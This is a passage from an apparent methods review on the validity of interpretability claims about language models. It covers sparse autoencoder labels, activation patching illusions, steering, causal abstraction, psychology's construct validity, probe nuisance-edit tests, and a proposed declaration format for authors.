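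Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 fell below that threshold when compared with an SAE of 768 features, which is 43 per cent rather than the third that Lin and Liu report. One of the 657 was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE had no similar feature. The researchers chose the threshold by judgement after exploratory analysis and set it at 0.4 for another model, so the percentage shouldn't be treated as a constant.

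The smaller SAE, with 768 features, nevertheless did well on a standard metric. Researchers replace the model's activations with zeros and measure how much worse it predicts text, then calculate how much of that decline they avoid by using the SAE's reconstruction instead. The smaller SAE avoided 91.5 per cent of it, but a researcher could not have told from that figure that features were missing.

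Larger SAEs have the opposite problem, because the penalty on active features favours combining several concepts into one feature. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six features, and a blue square would activate two of them, "blue" and "square". An SAE with room for nine could learn one feature for each combination, so a blue square would activate only one. The second solution is sparser, but it has found nothing new and has lost the separate concepts.

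Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts with labels such as science, famous people, German, and words that start with a capital E. A language model given the labels of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the breakdown is far from exact, because the parts accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation in the directions.

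Authors can reasonably say that an SAE's features depend on its size and training, and should report both. Lin and Liu go too far in concluding that the features are arbitrary up to rotation if there is no single correct set. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94 per cent of the features had a close match, which would be very unlikely if the directions were arbitrary. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found less agreement in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025).

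#### Wrong names

The studies by Heap and Leask largely do not challenge the labels themselves. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) checked by hand the labels that a language model had written for features in Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer. One feature in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee", but it was active on the token "coff" wherever that token appeared, including in "coffin".

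Another feature was labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but it was also active when a photographer adjusted a camera's exposure. A feature for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. A feature supposedly about climate change was active on more than 96 per cent of all tokens.

Some labels fitted their features well. A feature labelled as regret, mourning and sadness was active only on those subjects, and increasing its activation made the model's writing gloomier. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and didn't estimate how many labels are wrong.

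They did run a small test of whether labels can tell similar features apart. Layer 18 had five coffee features with slightly different names, such as "cafés and coffee culture" and "coffee and its cultural significance". For each feature, they chose ten words or phrases that suited its name, then measured how active all five features were on each set. After rescaling, the intended feature was the most active on only two of the five sets. An author who reports a feature for "coffee and its cultural significance" is therefore claiming more than the label can support, even if the feature is about coffee.

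### Activation patching

Researchers can patch a single direction v, of length 1, instead of a whole component. If h_A and h_B are the activations on prompts A and B, and the patch goes from A into B, the patched activations are

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

so that they have the value from prompt A along v, and the values from prompt B along every direction at right angles to it.

The best-known use of patching is probably *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), by Kevin Wang and colleagues, which studies how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The metric is the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Wang and colleagues used patching to trace a circuit of attention heads that produces the right name.

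The linking assumption in this kind of study is that the patched activity carries the information the researchers say it does, such as a name's position, and not some other difference between the two prompts. Lin and Liu would also want Wang and colleagues to state the assumptions that the circuit includes every route by which the model finds the name, that patching opens no parallel route, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour.

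Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how the assumption about parallel routes can fail when researchers patch a single direction. A good direction's activity must differ between the prompts, and changing it must affect the output. An illusion arises when a direction gets these two properties from different sources.

Let d be a disconnected direction, whose activity differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. Let m be a dormant direction, which could change the output but has the same activity on both prompts. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. Now patch along their mixture:

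v = (d + m) / √2

Suppose the activity along d is 4 on prompt A and 0 on prompt B, and the activity along m is 0 on both. Then v·h_A is 4/√2 and v·h_B is 0, so the patched activations are

h_B + (4/√2) × (d + m)/√2 = h_B + 2d + 2m

The 2d term has no effect, so the change in the answer comes entirely from the 2m term, even though neither prompt produced any activity along m. The patch therefore scores high on the metric, although the network doesn't produce its answer this way without the patch.

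MLP layers, which process each token separately, have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP compresses 3,072 internal numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the 3,072 have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one MLP that appeared to encode the position of the names in the indirect-object task, even though that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit Wang and colleagues traced.

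Lin and Liu describe the illusion as two directions at right angles that produce the same change. This doesn't match the original argument, in which a single patch along one direction misleads because that direction is a mixture. Lin and Liu also present the illusion as a correction to Wang and colleagues, but Makelov and colleagues relied on Wang and colleagues' circuit to argue that their own MLP direction was an illusion.

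The illusion might also arise because the layer contains two directions that both carry the names' positions and whose effects normally cancel, so that patching one upsets the balance. In that case, the patched direction does hold the information. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible as a general explanation because a great many layers would need such pairs. But they don't reject patching single directions, and for the same task they found another direction that did seem to carry the position. They supported this finding with further experiments on the mechanism. They argue that illusions are less likely in the residual stream than inside an MLP.

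### Attention-head roles

Papers often label an attention head by its function, such as "the head that selects the operation". Three kinds of evidence commonly support the label: removing the head damages the behaviour, a probe can read the relevant information from the head's activity, and restoring the original activity repairs the damage. Quirke found in June 2026 that this evidence is not enough to conclude that the head carries something reusable.

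The most instructive case is clock arithmetic in Qwen. Quirke set the output of five selected heads to zero, which reduced the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875. That is equivalent to dividing its probability by about 6.5. The greatest reduction on any other kind of question was 0.486, so the heads seemed to matter for clock arithmetic in particular. Quirke measured repair with

recovery = damage repaired / original damage

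Restoring the leading head's activity while the model read the question gave a recovery of 0.82, compared with 0.06 when it was restored only while the model answered. A probe could also classify the type of question from the heads' activity. By ordinary standards, the leading head is a good candidate for representing the operation.

Quirke then copied the head's activity from a question that required adding times into one that required subtracting them. If the activity represented addition, this should have moved the model towards the answer that addition would give. The model did move that way, by 1.209 in log-probability, but copying activity from a control question that asked for the same operation in different words moved it by 1.338. The patch was carrying over some general state of the prompt, so labelling the activity "addition" would have been wrong.

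All eight of the heads and sets of heads in Quirke's main table that had passed the repair test failed this transfer test. The effect was close to zero in some cases and clearly in the wrong direction in one. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions of each type.

Quirke also checked whether the method could detect a transferable state where one was known to exist. Adding a known task direction to Qwen raised success on a comparison task from 27 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. A small transformer trained for the purpose gave a positive result in one of three runs. So the failed transfers don't prove that no head carries a reusable operation, because the test may miss some that do.

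The claim that an attention head has a particular role depends on the linking assumption that the head's activity represents the same thing in every prompt the claim covers. It also depends on two causal assumptions, that zeroing the head removes only its own contribution and that patching its activity into another run transfers only the content named in the claim. The linking assumption can be false even when the head is necessary for the behavior, the content can be decoded from its activity, and restoring that activity within a single prompt repairs the behavior.

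### Steering

Steering adds αv to the activations h, or changes the strength of one SAE feature. Ronge and colleagues use the rule

f′ = f + cf

where f is the feature's normal strength and c is a number the researcher chooses, so that c = 0 leaves the model unchanged. The usual metric is how often the behaviour changes. If an author claims only to control the behaviour, the evidence is direct. The claim that the model itself uses the concept needs the assumption that steering works through the route the model ordinarily takes.

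A little algebra shows why control doesn't establish this. Suppose the model's score for some answer is simply y = u·h, where u is a fixed list of weights. After steering, the score is u·(h + αv), so it has changed by

α(u·v)

The change doesn't depend on the ordinary values of h, so it is the same whether activity along v varies with the concept, varies with something else, or is identical on every prompt the model receives. In the last case, the model can't be using the direction to tell prompts apart, but steering along it still works. Real networks are not linear like this, but the patching illusion shows that they can also have dormant directions.

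A small edit to a language model's weights can change its answer about where a landmark is, but the change does little to show that those weights stored the fact. Peter Hase and colleagues observed in 2023 that such edits work whether or not the fact appears to be stored in the edited weights. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the edit may open a dormant pathway, just as a patch can. The edit may still be enough for an engineer who only wants a different answer.

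Steering is also a poor way to check a feature's label. Ronge and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers have treated successful steering as evidence that a feature means what its label says. Someone who suppressed the "references to coffee" feature and asked only about breakfast drinks might well see coffee disappear and accept the label. Ronge and colleagues instead gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. The ordinary model continued with "coffin", while the model with the feature suppressed used words such as "casket". That result fits a feature for the token "coff" but not one for coffee, and they would not have seen it without a prompt unrelated to coffee.

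The steering strength can also affect the conclusion. With a feature for tennis at c = 1, the model's stated favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at c = 2. Trying several strengths and reporting only c = 2 would make the result look more impressive than it was. A failure to steer isn't proof that the concept is absent either, because Joshi and colleagues point to cases where a probe is highly accurate but steering along its direction doesn't reliably change behaviour.

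### Causal abstraction

To test whether a network follows a simple algorithm, researchers first need to say where each of the algorithm's variables is in the activations. They do this with an alignment map φ, a reversible function that transforms the activations h so that certain coordinates of φ(h) stand for a variable. They apply φ to the activations from two runs, copy those coordinates from one to the other, reverse the map, and let the network finish running. The share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer is often called interchange intervention accuracy.

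The identification assumptions, from Lin and Liu, are that the match holds under intervention and that the search for φ has not found an artefact. The linking assumption is that the coordinates stand for the variable. Whether they do depends on what kinds of map the researcher allows.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues warn against "just-so" stories that have no connection to a model's internal workings. Most researchers guard against them by making the map φ linear, on the hypothesis that networks store concepts as directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if φ can be any function, then under reasonable assumptions it can match any neural network to any algorithm, so a perfect score would be no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

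The network that adds three numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that some layer only stores the inputs a, b and c, and that the network adds them all together later. A researcher who believes that it first adds a and b can choose the map

φ(h) = (a + b, a, c)

This map is reversible, because b is the first coordinate minus the second. On 1 + 2 + 4 it gives (3, 1, 4), and on 5 + 3 + 6 it gives (8, 5, 6). Copying the 8 into the first run produces (8, 1, 4). Reversing the map gives a = 1, b = 7 and c = 4, so the network continues as if the question were 1 + 7 + 4 and answers 12. The hypothesis predicts 8 + 4, which is also 12. Every such swap will succeed if the network can add and can handle the implied value of b.

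Another researcher who believes the network first adds b and c could use (b + c, a, b) and score just as well. Each map computes its sum from the stored inputs, since neither sum exists as a separate quantity at that layer.

This example is easier than the general case because a linear map would be enough if the network stored the three numbers along separate directions. If the network scrambled them, only a more flexible map could recover them, and the theorem covers maps of unlimited flexibility. Requiring φ to be linear therefore excludes many spurious matches, but not all of them. Makelov and colleagues, for example, found their MLP direction with distributed alignment search, the standard method for learning a linear map.

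In the dilemma Sutter and colleagues describe, researchers who drop the linear restriction have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for greater accuracy. Lin and Liu's two assumptions don't address this. Even a flawless search would produce meaningless matches if it could choose any map. Authors should therefore state which maps the search allowed and why the network is likely to store the variable in a form those maps can recover.

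### Method by method

The identification column below applies to causal claims and to claims that the network itself learned or uses what the method found.

| Method | Linking assumption | Identification assumption | Known counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The score tracks the named concept and not something correlated with it | If the claim is about use: deletion removes all of the concept and nothing else | A clearly decodable plus–minus direction switched the answer in 0 of 32 trials each way (Quirke) |
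| Sparse autoencoder | The label describes what activates the feature in all the texts covered | The features come from the network's training, are complete and are atomic | Random networks got similar scores (Heap and colleagues); 43 per cent of features had no close match in a smaller SAE (Leask and colleagues); a "coffee" feature was active on "coffin" (Ronge and colleagues) |
| Activation patching | The prompts differ in the named concept, and the output score reflects it | The patch opens no idle route, and the circuit includes every route | A mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction changed the answer (Makelov and colleagues) |
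| Attention-head role | The head's activity stands for the same thing in every prompt covered | Removing or moving the activity affects nothing else | Moving "addition" into a subtraction question raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, and a control raised it by 1.338 (Quirke) |
| Steering | The direction stands for the named concept | Steering works through the route the model ordinarily uses | Edits changed facts in weights that didn't appear to store them (Hase and colleagues, as discussed by Makelov and colleagues) |
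| Causal abstraction | The network stores the variable in a form that the allowed maps can read | The match holds under intervention and is not an artefact of the search | With unrestricted maps, any network fits any algorithm (Sutter and colleagues) |

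## Testing the link and writing the declaration

Once authors write down a linking assumption, they need evidence for it. Psychologists have long had the same problem, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly and compare it with a test score. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. Its main new idea was construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named concept.

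### Construct validity

Two of the committee's members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* with an invented test. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. A researcher who only wants to predict sweating needs only this correlation. But a researcher who writes that the test measures proneness to anxiety has added an interpretation, and others fit the same correlation. Perhaps the test measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at such news.

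To choose between the two, the researcher needs evidence that fits one better than the other. In the example, the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Anxiety would produce this pattern, but ambition probably wouldn't. Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a concept to other concepts and to things people can observe. They wanted researchers to spell out enough of the network for others to accept or reject it. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince only one of them.

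Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked for evidence that independent ways of measuring the same concept agree (convergent) and that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of something else (discriminant). Psychologists had often neglected discriminant evidence. In 1936, R. L. Thorndike compared parts of a social intelligence test with parts of a mental alertness test. Three parts of the social test, each in a different format, correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the mental alertness part in the same format. Campbell and Fiske concluded that these results did not support treating social intelligence as a separate trait.

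They blamed many such failures on shared methods. For instance, when the same person rates a teacher's intelligence and voice, a good overall impression can raise both ratings. Agreement is therefore more convincing when the two methods have little in common.

Suppose a linear probe gives each biography a score meant to measure whether its subject is a surgeon or a nurse. If a second probe, trained on job advertisements, ranked the biographies in much the same order, that would be convergent evidence. A second probe trained on the same biographies would add less, because it would share any flaw in that dataset. Similar scores for men and women in the same occupation would be discriminant evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies a similar standard to language model benchmarks, by which scores for one ability should correlate more strongly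 with one another than with scores for other abilities.

### Two scores with the same accuracy

We can apply the two scores in Klein's algebraic argument, T and T + 0.5N, to these biographies. Here T is 1 for a surgeon and 0 for a nurse, and N is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman.

| Biography | T | N | Pure score, T | Mixed score, T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Man, nurse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
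| Woman, surgeon | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Man, surgeon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Klein measures decodability by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen surgeon scores higher than a randomly chosen nurse. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Both scores have an AUROC of 1, because even the mixed score ranks a female surgeon (1) above a male nurse (0.5). But anyone who treats the mixed score as an amount of surgeon-ness will conclude that male surgeons have 50% more of it than female surgeons.

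Klein uses several other measurements, and three of them are easy to work out from the table.

*Edit sensitivity* is the average change in the score when only the gender is changed, divided by the gap between the two occupations' average scores. If men and women are equally common in each occupation, the mixed score averages 1.25 for surgeons and 0.25 for nurses, a gap of 1. Changing a woman to a man adds 0.5, so the mixed score's sensitivity is 0.5. The pure score's sensitivity is 0.

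*Leakage* measures how well the score separates men from women within one occupation, calculated as the distance of the AUROC from 0.5. The mixed score separates them perfectly, so its leakage is 0.5, the maximum, while the pure score's leakage is 0. Leakage is a poor guide to the size of the problem, because a score of T + 0.01N would also have a leakage of 0.5 here, although its edit sensitivity would be only 0.01.

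The *conflict* test is the AUROC for occupation among only the people who go against the usual pattern, here female surgeons and male nurses. Both scores get 1, so the test does not detect the fault in this tidy example. It is more useful with real scores, which are noisy, because the mixed score's smaller margin (0.5 instead of 1) leads to more mistakes. A score of −N, which measures only gender, would also get 1, so Klein treats the test as a stress test and not as a measure of validity.

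### Editing only the nuisance

Klein took these measurements on probes for two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in four settings, comparing 70 ordinary probes for each model and setting. The probes differed in layer, type and training options. The main results come from training data in which the target and the nuisance agreed 90 per cent of the time. The table shows edit sensitivity among the probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

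| Target | Nuisance | Shift in Qwen | Shift in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service at a restaurant | Food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative product review | Words such as "not" | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Negative product review | Words such as "I" | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

Accuracy was almost useless for choosing between the biography probes. In Qwen, 65 of the 70 probes were equivalent to the best one, which had an AUROC of 0.998. A language model then produced 1,561 edited versions of biographies, changing only the pronouns, the gendered nouns and the first name. The edits didn't change anyone's profession, but they shifted some probes' scores by 9 per cent of the gap between surgeons and nurses and others by 42 per cent. The 90 per cent agreement in the training data was realistic, since 85 per cent of the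 surgeons in the original dataset are men and 91 per cent of the nurses are women.

Almost any edit moves a score a little, so Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms. Across the settings, these typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06 of the class gap. The smallest gender shifts were not much larger than the placebo shifts, but the largest were several times as large.

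The results also depend on whether the edits changed only what they should. Two language models compared each pair of texts without being told which one had been edited or what the edit was for. Klein kept a biography pair only if both judges found that the gender had changed and the occupation hadn't, with no other major change in meaning and no loss of fluency. About 93 per cent passed. When Klein planted errors to test the judges, they never both missed a changed occupation, but they both missed a mixture of male and female cues in 18 per cent of cases. On the restaurant reviews, which have human labels, 94 per cent of the accepted pairs were correct. The judges also rejected half of the correct pairs and often disagreed with each other.

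The two sets of edits to product reviews suggest that the sensitivity comes from correlations in the constructed training sets more than from natural associations. When Klein built training sets in which each nuisance agreed with the target 90 per cent of the time, first-person words such as "I" and "my" shifted the scores of competitive probes by a median of 0.12 to 0.17, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Natural associations should have produced the opposite pattern, because negation appears in 64 per cent of negative reviews and 30 per cent of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both. When the nuisance and target were unrelated in training, the average shift for near-best probes fell to within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and for both kinds of product-review edit. Authors can therefore prevent much of the problem by balancing their training data.

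Balancing didn't remove it completely. In the restaurant reviews, Qwen's median average shift fell to 0.07, but the median size of the individual shifts, ignoring their direction, was still 0.25. Some scores rose and others fell, so reporting only the average would have hidden most of the movement.

### Choosing a less sensitive probe

Researchers usually train several probes and keep the one that is most accurate on a development set, which is data reserved for such choices. Klein compared this with keeping the probe that has the best conflict score, which for the biographies is the probe that best separates female surgeons from male nurses. The second method requires gender labels for the development set but no edited texts.

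In Qwen, the rule reduced the biography probe's gender shift from 0.22 to 0.13 and lowered AUROC by only 0.001. Klein then added probes with the nuisance erased. To make one, the researcher calculates the average difference between men's and women's activations within each occupation, removes it from the activations, and trains the probe on what remains. The conflict rule selected an erased probe every time. The gender shift fell to 0.03, and the loss in AUROC was 0.002. Across all four settings, the average loss in AUROC was at most 0.012 with ordinary probes and 0.007 with erased ones. Choosing the probe with the lowest leakage was less reliable and increased sensitivity to negation.

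AUROC can fall further when the nuisance helps to predict the target. In Klein's fifth setting, the target was whether an online comment was toxic and the nuisance was whether it mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. With correlated training data, the most accurate probes tended to rank harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. In Qwen, the conflict rule with erased probes reduced the shift from 0.43 to 0.15 but lowered AUROC by 0.034. For ordinary probes that read only the last token, AUROC fell by 0.156. These results are less certain because the judges rejected most of the edits. Changing the group a comment mentions often changes what it claims.

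A low gender shift is evidence only about gender. The probe might still depend on how senior a person sounds, and Klein would need another set of edits to test that. The study also covers only linear probes, and it measures what a score tracks in a text without testing how the model uses that information. Klein therefore describes passing these checks as necessary but not sufficient for claiming that a direction measures a concept.

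### The other tests, in order

Authors can save a lot of work by running the easiest tests first. If the claim is that a network learned a concept, there is little point in designing a careful intervention for a probe that does equally well on a network with random weights.

#### Random networks and shuffled labels

The best-known baselines of this kind come from research on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, recount how Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods for making these maps in 2018. Many of the methods produced almost the same map after the researchers reset the network's weights or trained it on shuffled labels. A simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network, often produced a very similar picture. The maps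 had looked convincing because people also pay attention to edges.

For the biographies, an author would train the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen with random weights. If this probe does nearly as well, the author can't claim that training taught Qwen to represent occupation. As with sparse autoencoders, "occupation" might still be the correct label for the score.

The author would also shuffle the occupation labels and repeat the whole procedure, including choosing the best of seventy probes. Any accuracy above chance that remains is due to luck, selection or a mistake in the procedure. This baseline can't detect a dependence on gender, because shuffling the labels breaks their connection with gender as well as with occupation, so the mixed score would pass.

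#### New distributions

A score should also work on inputs that differ from the training data in ways irrelevant to the concept. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a direction in several language models tracks valence, meaning how good or bad an outcome is. The models moved through a maze described in text. At some point, an unavoidable wind carried them to a tile that added or subtracted 15 points. The researchers computed the direction by subtracting average activations after bad outcomes from those after good ones.

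If the direction measures the valence of the outcome itself, it should give the same reading whether the model sees the result as "+15" or as a sentence. It should also make no difference whether an earlier message announced the wind. Li and colleagues measured how much of the direction's accuracy survived each change:

retained share = (AUROC in the new condition − 0.5) / (AUROC in the original condition − 0.5)

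For Qwen3-4B, a direction computed from numerical results had an AUROC of 0.670 on such results and 0.648 on sentences. The retained share of its margin above chance (0.5) is therefore 0.148 / 0.170, or 0.87. A direction computed from announced episodes had an AUROC of 0.830 on those episodes and 0.580 on unannounced ones, a retained share of 0.080 / 0.330, or 0.24, even though both kinds of episode included the same numerical result. The equivalent shares for the other models were between 0.30 and 0.55.

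So the results depended on the announcement and hardly at all on the wording. In replayed transcripts, just swapping the good and bad announcements reversed the average difference between good and bad outcomes one turn after the wind. Some of the AUROCs are low to begin with, which makes the ratios less stable, but GPT-oss-20B showed a similar contrast with much higher starting AUROCs. Its AUROC fell from 0.942 to 0.930 when the wording changed, and from 0.886 to 0.711 when the announcement was missing.

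Li and colleagues note that the direction could still represent a kind of valence that includes expectations. That may be true, but an author who adopts this definition after seeing the results is making a new claim. Cronbach and Meehl required new data for any such reinterpretation. Li and colleagues advise authors to specify before they intervene which changes should alter the reading and which should not.

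Testing a probe on a new distribution exposes only the shortcuts that stop working there. Testing the biography probe on a different website might not reveal whether it relies on gender, because most surgeons on that site could be men too. A test set with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation would be far more informative, even if it came from the original site.

#### Interventions with predicted side effects

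To test a claim that the model uses the concept, the author has to change the activations. The author should predict what will stay the same as well as what will change. Suppose the author adds the biography probe's direction to the activations for a nurse. The model should become more likely to write that this person operates on patients, but its choice of pronouns shouldn't change. If "she" becomes "he", the direction probably represents gender as well. Klein's experiments edited only the text, so they didn't test this prediction.

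The maze study shows why an author should both add a direction and remove it. When Li and colleagues added the valence direction to Qwen3-4B's activations, at the strength that a real announcement produces, 3.8 per cent of the model's actions changed. Eight other directions of the same length, at right angles to the first, each changed at most 1 per cent, so the effect is specific to the valence direction. But a real announcement of a bad outcome changed about 41 per cent of actions, and removing the direction barely weakened the model's response to announcements. The difference between its behaviour after good and bad announcements fell from 0.313 to 0.303.

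So the direction can steer the model even if the model mainly relies on something else, at least at the layer tested. The information might reach the output through other layers or tokens, so the removal result doesn't prove that the model never uses the direction. The model's reliance on such directions can also change with training. After reinforcement learning in the maze, removing similar directions at three layers reduced the difference by 19 per cent, compared with 2 per cent before, though that comparison comes from only one training run.

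These experiments can rule out a name when the predictions based on it fail, but they can't detect side effects that nobody measured. For example, an author who checked only pronouns would not notice that a direction also encodes seniority.

#### Inputs where the name and the activation disagree

The last test is a search for counterexamples, which can start from either the name or the activation. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, study image classifiers and start from the name. They propose names for a neuron based on the images that activate it most, then use an image generator to make new pictures from each name. For one neuron, they proposed "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The neuron's activation rate was 0.26 on pictures generated from the first name and 0.98 on pictures generated from the second.

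In a larger network, names from this method had an average activation rate of 86 per cent across many neurons, compared with 58 per cent for the best rival method using the same list of concepts. Some of that lead is probably due to the method's use of the activation rate to weed out bad names. A high rate also doesn't show that a neuron responds only to the named concept. The neuron might be just as active on straight coats, and finding out requires checking what else activates it. Researchers who start from the activation find errors of that kind, such as the "coffee" feature that was active on "coffin".

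An author with a biography probe can look for rival explanations by hand. The most useful biographies to read are those of the highest-scoring nurses and the lowest-scoring surgeons. If the high-scoring nurses are mostly men, or mostly run hospital departments, the author can test whether the probe may be tracking gender or seniority instead.

The search should use inputs that were not used to choose the name. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that a group of texts may share vocabulary but not meaning, and still get a confident name. A language model that judges the name against the same texts may then rate it as coherent.

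When a probe's score conflicts with a human label, sometimes the label is wrong. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it agreed roughly with what felt hot, and later trusted over touch because it proved more regular. An author may therefore reject a human label that conflicts with a probe, but needs to set the rule for doing so before searching for counterexamples. Otherwise, the author could dismiss every counterexample as a labelling error. Finding no counterexamples supports the link mildly, and how much depends on how thorough the search was.

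### A declaration for the biography probe

Cronbach and Meehl wanted test reports to make clear what interpretation the author proposes, how well supported the author thinks it is, and what evidence and reasoning led to that view. A declaration can give the same information for a probe. The example below is for a Qwen probe chosen by the conflict rule from a group that includes erased probes. The results are Klein's, but the wording and thresholds are illustrative.

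| Part | Full declaration | Perfunctory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A linear score on Qwen2.5-7B's activations, averaged over the text, measures whether a biography describes a surgeon or a nurse. This is not a claim that the model learned the distinction in training or uses it. | The model represents occupation. |
| Linking assumption | The score tracks occupation. If occupation stays the same, changing any other attribute shifts the average score by less than 0.10 of the gap between surgeons and nurses. | The probe's direction captures occupation. |
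| Rival readings | The score partly tracks gender, seniority or a handful of specialist words. | Other factors may play a role. |
| Tests and results | Gender-only edits shifted the score by 0.03, compared with 0.22 for the probe chosen for accuracy alone. The cost in AUROC was 0.002. Synonym edits typically shifted probes' scores by 0.01 to 0.06. Not tested: seniority, specialist words, shuffled labels. | The probe achieves an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out biographies. |
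| Scope | Surgeons and nurses in the BiasBios dataset, with training data in which 90 per cent of surgeons are men and 90 per cent of nurses are women. Other occupations and models are outside the claim. | Future work could examine other datasets. |
| What would refute it | On new biographies, edits to gender or seniority alone shift the average score by 0.10 or more, or the AUROC for female surgeons against male nurses is below 0.90. | Failure to decode occupation from the activations. |

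The claim does not cover whether Qwen learned the distinction, because there is no random-network baseline to support that. An author would have to run that baseline to claim that it did, and would also need an identification assumption and the relevant intervention to claim that Qwen uses the distinction.

### How a reviewer can tell them apart

A quick check is to replace "occupation" with "sentiment" throughout both declarations. The full declaration stops making sense at the linking assumption, where the researchers measure shifts against the gap between surgeons and nurses, but the perfunctory one still makes sense apart from the word "biographies", because nothing else in it depends on what they measured.

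Next, the reviewer can ask whether each result would have looked different if a rival interpretation were true. An AUROC above 0.99 would have looked the same, because dozens of Klein's probes reached that level while differing widely in how much they depended on gender. The gender edits could easily have given the opposite result, as they did for the probe chosen for accuracy alone.

The refutation row usually gives the clearest answer. Leavitt and Morcos show how to improve a hypothesis in stages, using one about neurons that respond selectively to a single feature. The "very weak" version is that such neurons are the foundation of a network's function, which nobody can test because "foundation" could mean almost anything. The "weak" version predicts only that such neurons exist. The "strong" version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects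 in proportion to their selectivity, and contrasts this with a rival prediction about directions spread across many neurons. "Failure to decode occupation" belongs with the weak version. It is a possible result, but the researchers already knew it hadn't happened when they wrote it down.

Reviewers also need to know when researchers set their thresholds. The 0.10 threshold in the example would mean little if someone chose it after seeing the 0.03 result, and a dated analysis plan would show which came first. Deciding whether the untested items matter takes more judgement. A reviewer might excuse the missing seniority test in a paper about probing methods but require the test if a company planned to use the score to sort job applications.

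Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that psychologists widely use the term "construct validity" but few test it in the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended. Similarly, a declaration that mentions construct validity in every row and lists ten rival readings is still perfunctory if the researchers haven't tested any of those readings.

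## What existing checklists ask authors to state

In 2026, researchers who submitted an interpretability paper to NeurIPS or to a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) had to fill in a checklist. Other fields have many more checklists. One collection for health research contains over 500 reporting guidelines, according to *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023). Most items concern data, code, statistics or ethics, and it is hard to find one about why a measurement should stand for the concept an author names.

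We can compare the lists by imagining the researchers at the invented company filling in each one. They found a direction that tracked refund requests and, in good faith, called it "anger". If they could complete a checklist honestly without explaining why the direction should stand for anger, that checklist doesn't cover the linking assumption.

### The conference checklists

NeurIPS (2021) developed its checklist with dozens of researchers and took some of the wording from an earlier reproducibility checklist. The 2026 version has 16 items, covering topics such as code, error bars, licences and the use of language models. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable. If they leave the checklist out, the organisers reject the paper without review.

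Four of the items involve assumptions. For the first, authors confirm that the claims in their abstract and introduction match their results, and they should mention important assumptions in those sections. For the third, they must state the "full set of assumptions" behind each theorem. For the seventh, they should state the statistical assumptions behind error bars, such as normally distributed errors. The second item, on limitations, is the most relevant to interpretability. Authors should point out strong assumptions and how well the results would hold if those assumptions failed. According to the guidance, "empirical results often depend on implicit assumptions, which should be articulated".

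A linking assumption is usually an implicit assumption behind an empirical result, so a reviewer could already quote that sentence to an author who has not stated one. But the guidance illustrates the item with independent data, noiseless settings and facial recognition in poor light, so readers will probably think about statistics and datasets. The researchers at the company could answer "yes" and cite a paragraph admitting that they tested one model on four hundred messages.

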